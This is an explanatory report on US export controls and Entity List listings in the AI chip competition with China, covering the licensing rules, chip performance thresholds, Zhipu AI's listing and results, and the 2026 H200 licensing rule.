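# Export controls and entity-list sanctions in the AI competition between the United States and China

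## What are export controls and the Entity List?

An export control is a law that requires government permission (a licence) to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the chips used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), with China as the main target. The US government also keeps a list of named foreign organisations, the Entity List, to which nobody may supply controlled American products without a licence. China has responded with its own lists and with controls on minerals that chipmakers need.

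The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gives a military reason for the chip rules. BIS (2023) argued that models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons of mass destruction and improve surveillance, and that China wants the chips to overtake American military power. It also cited the law's broader finding that US security depends on keeping the lead in science and technology. That finding gives BIS broad discretion, since almost any advance by a foreign competitor narrows that lead.

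Since late September 2026, US officials have often written "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". President Trump ordered the change in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies follow the order unevenly. The order borrows its definition from the existing statute on artificial intelligence, so a BIS press release about "SI chips" concerns the same chips as before. This report uses "AI" throughout.

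### The law and the licence

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. According to BIS, the act directs the president to control exports, re-exports (onward shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, along with some activities by Americans that are connected with weapons programmes. BIS carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Anyone who wilfully breaks them risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

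BIS can move fast under this law. It often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect while the bureau is still collecting public comments. Companies complained about this after October 2022, when many struggled to understand the new chip controls. BIS replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. The bureau still issues such rules. On 16 November 2026 it filed one on the use of American chips over the internet, which took effect three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

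A company that needs a licence applies to BIS and names the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS then decides according to its review policy for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of approval, it normally grants the licence. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. In practice, the same licence requirement can be close to a ban or mostly paperwork, depending on the policy. BIS can also change the policy without changing the requirement. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this kind of change for certain chips in January 2026.

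### Item, destination, use and user

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product's classification, destination, end user and end use (BIS, 2022).

The Commerce Control List gives each kind of sensitive product a code. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Anything under BIS's jurisdiction that is not on the list is labelled EAR99. This category covers most ordinary goods, which can usually be exported without a licence.

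BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most relevant here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China (and, for these purposes, Hong Kong). BIS usually names Macau alongside it. Membership follows the State Department's arms rules. After the State Department took Cambodia off its own list in November 2025, BIS changed D:5 to match. For AI chips, licensing also depends on where a company is based. A company with its headquarters or a parent in a D:5 country needs a licence for the chips even at an office or data centre elsewhere. This has been the rule since November 2023, and BIS restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

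End-use controls depend on how the buyer intends to use the item. The oldest ones forbid unlicensed exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and in 2022 BIS added others for supercomputers and advanced chip factories. End-user controls, of which the Entity List is the best known, depend on who the buyer is.

A Californian wholesaler can ship plain power cables, which are EAR99, to a shop in Shanghai without a licence. It needs a licence to ship the same cables for use in a missile programme, and generally needs one to ship them to a Chinese company on the Entity List. A German firm can generally install a top AI chip in Frankfurt without a licence, but the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs one.

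### How an organisation gets onto the Entity List

The standard of proof for listing an organisation is fairly low. Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, the section of the regulations on listing, officials need "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They don't have to show that it broke a law. The regulation's examples include supporting terrorism, supplying weapons against US interests and obstructing an American inspector who comes to check where a product ended up. Protecting human rights counts as a foreign policy interest. An organisation can also qualify through no fault of its own if its government keeps inspectors away. American persons are exempt. BIS (2008) expanded the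 grounds for listing.

A committee makes the decision. The End-User Review Committee has members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense (now also called War) and Energy, with the Treasury joining where appropriate, and Commerce holds the chair. Its procedure, in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, runs as follows:

1. Any member department proposes a name, and the chair sends the proposal to the others.
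2. The committee votes within 30 days, unless all members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a name.
3. A department that dislikes the result can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board, and finally to the president.
4. BIS drafts the new entry and publishes it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

The committee must vote on a proposed listing by a deadline, but a company it votes to list is not on the Entity List until BIS publishes the entry. BIS has no deadline for publishing, so the administration can delay the listing indefinitely.

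BIS can also notify a particular supplier, in an "is informed" letter, that sales to a particular customer now need a licence. It can give this notice orally if written notice follows within two working days. BIS never has to publish the customer's name.

Each entry on the Entity List specifies which products need a licence and how applications will be reviewed. Entries for Chinese companies usually require a licence for everything subject to the EAR and set a presumption of denial. Most of the exemptions that let goods ship without a licence are also unavailable. The supplier is legally responsible for obtaining the licence whenever the listed organisation takes part in the deal, whether as purchaser, intermediary or final user. A listing does not freeze the company's money or stop it from selling its own products to Americans, though other laws can.

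Getting off the list is harder than getting on. A listed organisation can write to the committee's chair to ask for removal, but it has to persuade the members that it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume, or that it no longer poses the risk. The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to BIS. Removal takes a unanimous vote, so one department out of four or five can keep a company on the list unless the others escalate the dispute and win. An organisation can't appeal the committee's decision on its request within BIS. BIS has removed at least one party because the committee approved its request.

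### How American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips come from factories outside the United States, chiefly in Taiwan. Nvidia, for example, designed its H100 AI chip in California and released it in 2022, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it in Taiwan. If a Taiwanese dealer then sells one to a buyer in Shanghai, why should an American bureau have any say?

BIS's *Part 734* sets out which goods are subject to the EAR. They include goods inside the United States and American-made goods anywhere. A foreign product is also included if controlled American parts make up enough of its value, usually more than 25 per cent for exports to China. These rules do not clearly cover a chip made in Taiwan.

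The foreign direct product rule treats a foreign-made product as subject to US law if it was made using American technology, whatever the product contains. An AI chip can meet this test in two ways. It may be the direct product of controlled technology or software, such as an American chip design or the software engineers used to draw it. Or it may come from a factory in which a major piece of equipment is itself the product of American technology. Nvidia's H100 meets the test both ways because it is an American design made in TSMC's factories, which rely on machines from American suppliers. The chip must also belong to a controlled category, such as 3A090. By April 2026 the rule covered such chips bound for any country.

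Whether a sale subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on the four facts above. Here the product is a 3A090 chip and the destination is in D:5, so the Taiwanese dealer has to apply to BIS for a licence before selling it to the buyer in Shanghai. BIS has changed how it would answer such an application several times. A dealer who sells without a licence risks American penalties and a place on the Entity List, which is a serious threat to a business that depends on American chips.

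Companies on the Entity List can face very different restrictions because some entries carry a footnote that extends US controls to more foreign-made products. An entry without a footnote covers only products already subject to the EAR, so a chip of modest performance made in Taiwan might still be legal to sell to a listed company. Under footnote 1 or 4, a foreign-made product of any performance level becomes subject to US law if it was made with one of many common kinds of American technology and the seller knows that the listed company is involved. Footnote 5 applies a similar rule to chipmaking equipment.

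### Why AI is exposed to these controls

AI developers need data, skilled people, methods and compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI models. Data and methods spread easily, and published research is outside the EAR, but compute requires very large numbers of physical machines. Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of H100 time, on up to 16,000 chips at once. A single H100 would have needed roughly 3,500 years. Every answer a finished model generates for a user also takes compute.

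BIS therefore needs a way to say how powerful a chip is. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

An operation is a simple piece of arithmetic. Chip companies count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, then multiply by the number of circuits doing this and by their speed to get operations per second (Qualcomm, 2024). The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. The formula includes it because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so the raw count alone would overstate its performance. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion, which gives almost the same score, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The main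 threshold that BIS set in 2023 was 4,800. TPP is a crude measure because it leaves out memory, which often determines how quickly a chip can run an existing model.

Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia designs most of those on the open market, with AMD a distant second, and TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones. Two South Korean companies and one American company make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and much of the other equipment comes from the United States and Japan. A government with influence over a few firms in friendly countries can therefore restrict everyone else's supply. Few other industries are so easy to restrict, which is probably the main reason American policy on Chinese AI has centred on hardware.

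Finished models are much harder to control. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Published software is not subject to the EAR, so a Chinese company can generally use and build on an American open-weight model without a licence.

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one, does not even need a release. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This still takes chips, but far fewer than creating the stronger model did, and no product has to cross a border. The White House has complained about copying in general. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale"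 campaigns to steal leading American AI. Limits on chip sales do little to stop this when the copier needs only an account from the American side.

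## What changes for an AI developer put on the Entity List?

Any AI company based in China already needs a licence for the best American chips. Being added to the Entity List extends that requirement to everything else subject to the EAR, including ordinary servers and business software. How much this hurts a company depends on what it still buys from American suppliers. Zhipu AI is a good test case because it went public in Hong Kong a year after it was added to the Entity List and has had to publish its accounts.

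### The case against Zhipu

Professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019. The company develops the GLM family of language models. It has called itself Z.ai abroad since 2025 and appears in some filings as Knowledge Atlas Technology. By 2024 it was China's second-largest seller of large language models by revenue, though it had only 6.6 per cent of the market. Its investors have included the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent, according to BusinessWorld.

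BIS put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List on 16 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its one-sentence explanation in the Federal Register (2025) is that the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The notice names no military customer, contract or product. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. BIS doesn't have to publish its evidence, so outsiders can't check the accusation.

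Zhipu's entries set the usual terms for a Chinese company. Suppliers need a licence to send it anything subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. The entries carry no footnote, so suppliers can still sell Zhipu some less powerful foreign-made chips without a licence.

### What the listing forbids and what it leaves alone

The licence requirement applies to sales inside China as well as to exports. A dealer in Beijing who stocks an ordinary American server can generally sell it to an unlisted start-up without a licence, but needs one to sell it to Zhipu. The same rule applies to American network equipment, commercial engineering software and unpublished technical know-how, including much of the help that a supplier's engineers would normally give a customer.

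A listing also matters when Washington relaxes the China-wide rules. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain AI chips to Chinese buyers. Zhipu's Entity List entry did not change, so only its unlisted rivals gained a chance of a licence.

| Action | Does the listing by itself require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Selling Zhipu an American-made server or commercial software | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse |
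| Selling it a modest chip made in Taiwan | Only if the chip is already subject to the EAR |
| Giving it unpublished American source code or know-how | Yes |
| Renting it time on chips in a data centre | Generally no, though the remote access rule of November 2026 restricts large-scale use |
| Downloading and running its open-weight models | No |
| Paying to use its online service | No, though the material a user sends may need one |
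| Buying its shares or advising it on a share sale | No, though other sanctions can forbid investment |

The rental row follows from BIS's long-standing position that selling computing time is not an export of the machine. The customer receives a service, and the chips stay with the data centre's owner.

Americans can use Zhipu's models because the rule controls what goes to a listed company, not what comes from it. Zhipu published GLM-5, its main model of February 2026, on the American site Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report by Zhipu and Tsinghua, thanks Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, where two of the largest American cloud companies host the model and sell access to it.

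The rules are less clear for Zhipu's own online service. An American programmer who pastes unpublished code into it is sending software to a listed company, which could require a licence under the plain wording of the rule even if the code is EAR99. Running the published model on one's own computer avoids this problem. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could itself break American rules, because Huawei probably had them made without the necessary licences. Zhipu relies partly on those chips, but the warning did not cover the models that run on them.

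A listing doesn't cut a developer off from published American software either. Zhipu's engineers adapted vLLM and SGLang to work on Chinese chips. Both are open-source programs for running AI models, and both grew out of American universities. The listing also didn't stop the engineers from using American models to evaluate their new model, however they got access. According to *GLM-5*, they used a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to mark answers in one test and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to inspect websites that the new model had built.

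### Zhipu after January 2025

Before it went public, Zhipu told investors that it had not relied on any item subject to the EAR between 2022 and mid-2025. Its sanctions lawyers advised that being on the Entity List had not materially harmed the company and would not, and its directors agreed as long as Washington did not widen the restrictions. The claim about EAR items is hard to take literally, because most Chinese developers in those years trained their models on Nvidia chips, which are subject to the EAR. It makes more sense if Zhipu mostly rented its computing power and did not count rented chips as items it had received.

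The accounts fit that reading. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports that capital expenditure fell by 84 per cent, from RMB462 million to RMB75 million, while research and development spending rose by 45 per cent to RMB3.18 billion. The company attributed most of the increase in its cost of sales to fees for computing services. The listing may have led it to buy fewer machines, or renting may have suited a fast-growing business.

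Z.ai also moved towards Chinese chips, though the evidence is much better for running models on them than for training. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator that eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026) describes as trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its results were respectable but short of the best. On a test of drawing English text in pictures, GLM-Image scored 95.2 per cent and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored 98.9 per cent, according to *Refining Words in Pictures*. On a test of following complicated descriptions, GLM-Image scored 84.8 per cent and Seedream 88.6 per cent.

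Zhipu has not confirmed the widespread belief that it trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips too, according to a Hugging Face post titled *GLM-5*, which attributes the claim to Reuters. The technical report of the same name describes running the finished model, not training it, on chips from seven Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. To fit GLM-5 onto a single Huawei server, Zhipu's engineers stored much of it as 4-bit numbers, and they rewrote the core routines for Huawei's processors. The report says the result matches "dual-GPU international clusters", but it doesn't name the foreign chips and compares them with a whole Huawei server, so we can infer little about how good each Huawei chip is.

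By summer the scale was much larger. The company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* describes a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips for running models and says the cost of generating text has fallen by 80 per cent since the start of the year. The main technical constraint is the chips' memory, which holds too little data and moves it too slowly, making very long documents especially hard to process. The engineers worked around this by having the chips do extra calculation so that they move less data, and tripled performance on the same hardware. They say the cost per token (a word or piece of a word) on coding tasks is about the same as on mainstream imported chips.

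None of this slowed the release of new models before mid-2026. Zhipu went through six versions in about 11 months, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3, and its score on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 32 to 60. The change was clearest in cybersecurity. GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.6. By the time of the interim results, a later GLM model had reached 84.5 per cent, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) had already reported in June that Zhipu was closing the gap in this field.

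Zhipu also had no trouble raising money. Within ten weeks of the listing, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had invested. In January 2026 Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion on the Hong Kong exchange, with the British law firm Linklaters (2026) as its Hong Kong and US counsel. Eleven large investors, including the Chinese insurer Taikang Life, took nearly 70 per cent of the shares, Caixin Global (2025) reported. Small investors applied for more than 1,159 times the shares on offer to them, and the price rose 13 per cent on the first day, according to China Daily (2026). A later sale of new shares raised HK$31.41 billion (about $4 billion), according to Conventus Law, which was seven times the amount raised in the flotation. By mid-2026 the company's market value was about $119 billion, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence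 Startup Zhipu AI* (2026).

Revenue grew from RMB312 million in 2024 to RMB724 million in 2025, and reached RMB954 million in the first half of 2026 alone. The company still lost RMB4.7 billion in 2025 and RMB2.1 billion in the first half of 2026.

Foreign sales are harder to measure. Zhipu claims a presence in 218 countries and regions, but that count doesn't show how much revenue it earns there. Its figures for models installed on customers' own machines are more useful. Buyers in Malaysia and Singapore paid RMB17.9 million for these in the first half of 2025, up from RMB1.1 million in all of 2024, and accounted for 11 per cent of that business. Sales elsewhere abroad, including the United States, came to RMB0.9 million. These sums are small, but sales in Malaysia and Singapore grew in the months when worried foreign customers would have been most likely to leave.

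### The companies listed in 2019

BIS listed Zhipu over its research, but it had listed other Chinese AI companies earlier over how their products were used. In October 2019 it added SenseTime and Megvii, best known for facial recognition, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. It accused them of involvement in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

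SenseTime could avoid the restrictions most easily, because BIS listed only its Beijing subsidiary. When SenseTime prepared to sell shares in 2021, it told investors that the restrictions did not apply to the rest of the group. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that SenseTime had used other subsidiaries to obtain restricted American components. SenseTime also built one of the largest AI data centres in China. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends a listing to companies that the listed company owns, but not to its parent, so it would only partly close such a gap. An American investment ban did hurt SenseTime in December 2021, but the Treasury imposed it under a different law.

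Megvii had applied to list its shares in Hong Kong six weeks before it was put on the Entity List, with Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and JPMorgan as sponsors. Goldman then said it would review its role. The application lapsed in early 2020, and in 2024 Megvii gave up a later attempt to list in Shanghai. Being on the Entity List probably contributed to these failures, though Megvii was also losing money and investors had become less interested in facial recognition. Megvii was less exposed technically because it already had its own software for training models, which it published in 2020 as MegEngine.

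iFlytek's clearest loss was its five-year research collaboration with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which MIT ended in 2020, less than two years after it began. The Financial Times reported that iFlytek later rented time on Nvidia's A100 chips, which it could no longer buy. In October 2023, iFlytek opened a computing cluster with Huawei and began training its Spark language models there. Its revenue grew from about RMB10 billion in 2019 to RMB23 billion in 2024.

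In October 2022 BIS added footnote 4 to all three companies' entries, so they formally face tighter limits on foreign-made chips than Zhipu does.

### Beijing's academy and Inspur

In March 2025 the Trump administration listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, and six subsidiaries of Inspur, one of the world's largest makers of AI servers. BIS accused the academy of developing large AI models for defence and the subsidiaries of helping to build supercomputers for the Chinese military.

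BAAI could no longer receive even ordinary American equipment without a licence. It called the decision groundless. Its published research was not subject to the EAR, and it continued to release open models and develop FlagOS, software that lets the same AI program run on different makers' chips. Some foreign scientists still spoke at its annual conference that June, including the Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton.

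Inspur had more to lose, because it builds servers around other companies' chips. BIS listed the parent company in March 2023, but a listing did not then extend automatically to subsidiaries, so the server business could keep buying many American parts until the 2025 entries. Even so, the main server company's revenue rose by 90 per cent in the first half of 2025, to about RMB80 billion. It may have been using stockpiled parts in those months, so the figure is weak evidence about the longer term.

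### A signal or a serious harm?

Some observers see a listing of this kind mainly as a public accusation by the United States that a company is helping China's military, with little effect on a developer that was already cut off from the best chips. Others expect real damage, much of it because third parties become cautious. In January 2025, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) forecast a loss of business confidence and harm to cooperation abroad.

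Zhipu's growth doesn't show whether the listing held it back, because the company might have grown faster without it. Some evidence suggests it would have. Zhipu reported that demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February 2026, and Mo and Chen of Reuters reported that it raised the price of access to its models by 83 per cent in the first quarter. A company that can raise prices that much and still not meet demand would sell more if it had more chips.

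The listing may not have caused the shortage. Zhipu's managers described tight supply as an industry-wide problem, in China and abroad, according to Dolphin Research's notes of a call with investors. They had an interest in saying so, but other evidence points the same way. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that new American limits on overseas computing threatened delays at both Zhipu and its rival Moonshot AI, which is not on the Entity List. This suggests that Zhipu was still using American chips abroad nearly two years after its listing, and that Moonshot was similarly vulnerable. Developers that are not on the list also adapt their models to Chinese chips.

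The evidence gives somewhat more support to the prediction that partners would be cautious. Megvii had three American banks as sponsors in 2019, whereas Zhipu's only sponsor was a Chinese bank, China International Capital Corporation. That may reflect Zhipu's place on the Entity List, or only American finance's general retreat from Chinese technology. However, a British law firm, two American cloud services and a growing number of customers in South-East Asia still dealt with Zhipu. Being on the list may even have helped Zhipu at home, where it received state-backed money in March 2025, although Chinese cities were competing to fund AI companies at the time.

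On this evidence, the listing was more a signal than a serious blow to Zhipu, at least up to mid-2026. Its effects are hard to separate from those of the China-wide rules, but it probably did much less harm. It could do more if BIS added a footnote to Zhipu's entry, or if Zhipu's unlisted competitors could freely obtain American chips.

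## Which American AI chips may be sold to China?

Chinese companies that are not on the Entity List can buy some American AI chips, but nearly all the useful ones require a licence. In early December 2026, BIS was still considering applications for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case, but refusing applications for faster chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The US government has moved the limit five times since 2022. Nvidia responded to each of the early changes with a chip just under the new limit.

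The table gives the makers' figures for the main chips. Memory speed is how fast a chip can read its own memory, and link speed is how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Both are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed | Link speed | When the US first restricted sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 900 | 2022 |
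| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 | 2023 |
| Nvidia H800 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 | 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 | From its release |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | about 900 | From its release |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | From its release |

### How Nvidia designed around the limits

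The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the first limits in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They applied only to chips with both a computing score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as total processing performance (TPP), and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. BIS reviewed license applications for sales to China under a presumption of denial, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

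The A100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, reached both thresholds, and the newer H100 far exceeded them. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had the same computing power but slower links. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so these two could be sold without one. The slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model, which was close to the best American models of its day, on 2,048 H800s.

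In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a test, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. BIS also wanted to stop buyers from putting together many smaller chips to match one restricted chip, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It therefore added a measure called performance density:

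performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The controls also extended to weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS argued that chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed within these limits. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just under 3.2.

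The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, but it keeps the H100's fast links between chips and has faster memory. It is therefore poor value for training a large model but rather good at running a finished one, a strength that TPP does not measure.

### The Diffusion Rule and the H20 reversal

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 left 18 close US partners almost unrestricted and kept the near-ban on China. It capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. It also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. One aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries.

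The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Direct sales to China did not become easier, because the older rules still applied.

A month earlier the same administration had tightened those rules. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that a licence was now required for the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS did this by letter instead of publishing a new threshold, and it imposed a similar requirement on AMD's MI308. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock it could no longer sell. It then prepared another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, with slower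 and cheaper memory.

The H20 still required a licence, but the policy behind that requirement lasted only three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the change by saying the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and he also linked the change to a deal on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. Twenty former officials and security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had urged Lutnick to reverse the decision. They argued that the H20 was better than the H100 at running models and would help China's most advanced developers.

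The revenue share was also legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Little money changed hands, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent payment to the government. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. For sales to China and Macau, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have both:

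- a TPP below 21,000
- a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second

The MI325X falls just under the first limit, and the B200 exceeds both. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which the same administration had blocked nine months earlier.

A chip below the limits qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must also certify that it meets a long list of conditions. If it can't, the presumption of denial applies.

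BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States. If the Taiwanese dealer in the earlier example applied to send an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would still presume denial. To qualify for case-by-case review, TSMC's chips must therefore be shipped to the United States first. There, an independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the deal.

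This detour also lets the government collect its 25 per cent. A day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of chips within two narrow bands of TPP and memory speed, one covering the H200 and the other the MI325X. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) observed that the exemptions cover nearly every use inside the United States, so in practice the tariff seems to apply to chips on their way to China. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form. Pillsbury also suggested that companies might avoid the tariff, since customs law lets them bring in goods duty-free for testing if they later send them abroad.

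Other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any order from a US customer or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for the United States. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, warned the Commerce Department that a worldwide shortage of memory chips would make this requirement hard to meet.

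A company's total exports of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed 50 per cent of its shipments of that chip for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in TPP, counting from the chip's first American shipment to the date of the application.

Suppose a company called Cedar makes a chip with a TPP of 15,000. It has shipped 400,000 of the chips to American customers and 150,000 to China, and it now applies to ship another 60,000 to China.

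- Shipped in the United States: 400,000 × 15,000 = 6 billion TPP
- Cap for China and Macau: 50 per cent of 6 billion = 3 billion TPP
- Exports including the new order: 210,000 × 15,000 = 3.15 billion TPP

The order exceeds the cap by 150 million TPP, or 10,000 chips. Cedar could cut the order to 50,000 chips or wait until it had sold another 20,000 in the United States. Counting chips gives the same answer as counting TPP because the cap compares sales of the same chip in the two countries.

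The cap is looser than it sounds, because it counts all past American sales and applies to each model separately. A popular chip that has been on sale for two years therefore has a large allowance. But a chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. Nvidia therefore can't use this route for a new China-only chip like the H20.

The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no company on the Entity List takes part in the deal or gets remote access to them. Alibaba, for instance, could not rent its licensed H200s to Zhipu, which is on the list, although a listing does not usually prevent a company from renting chips. The exporter must also describe the buyer's security and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must name the intended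 users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer needs BIS's agreement to pass on models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed.

BIS can check this information, but much of it comes from the buyer through an exporter that wants the sale. The rule's main independent check is a laboratory that examines the chips but not the customer.

### Approvals and deliveries

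By spring 2026 Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, and Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* attributed this to delays at BIS. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received any, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few".

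Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November, however, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in ECRA to publish the figures. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about one in four. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers, counting subsidiaries with their parents:

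| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

The records, dated 11 May 2026, list these sales as "Approved, not shipped". Between then and mid-July, BIS also cleared the server maker Maginfra and a unit of the telecoms company ZTE to buy H200s, and a Kingsoft subsidiary to buy AMD chips, Forkast reported.

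Large deliveries then depended on Beijing, which decided import requests case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

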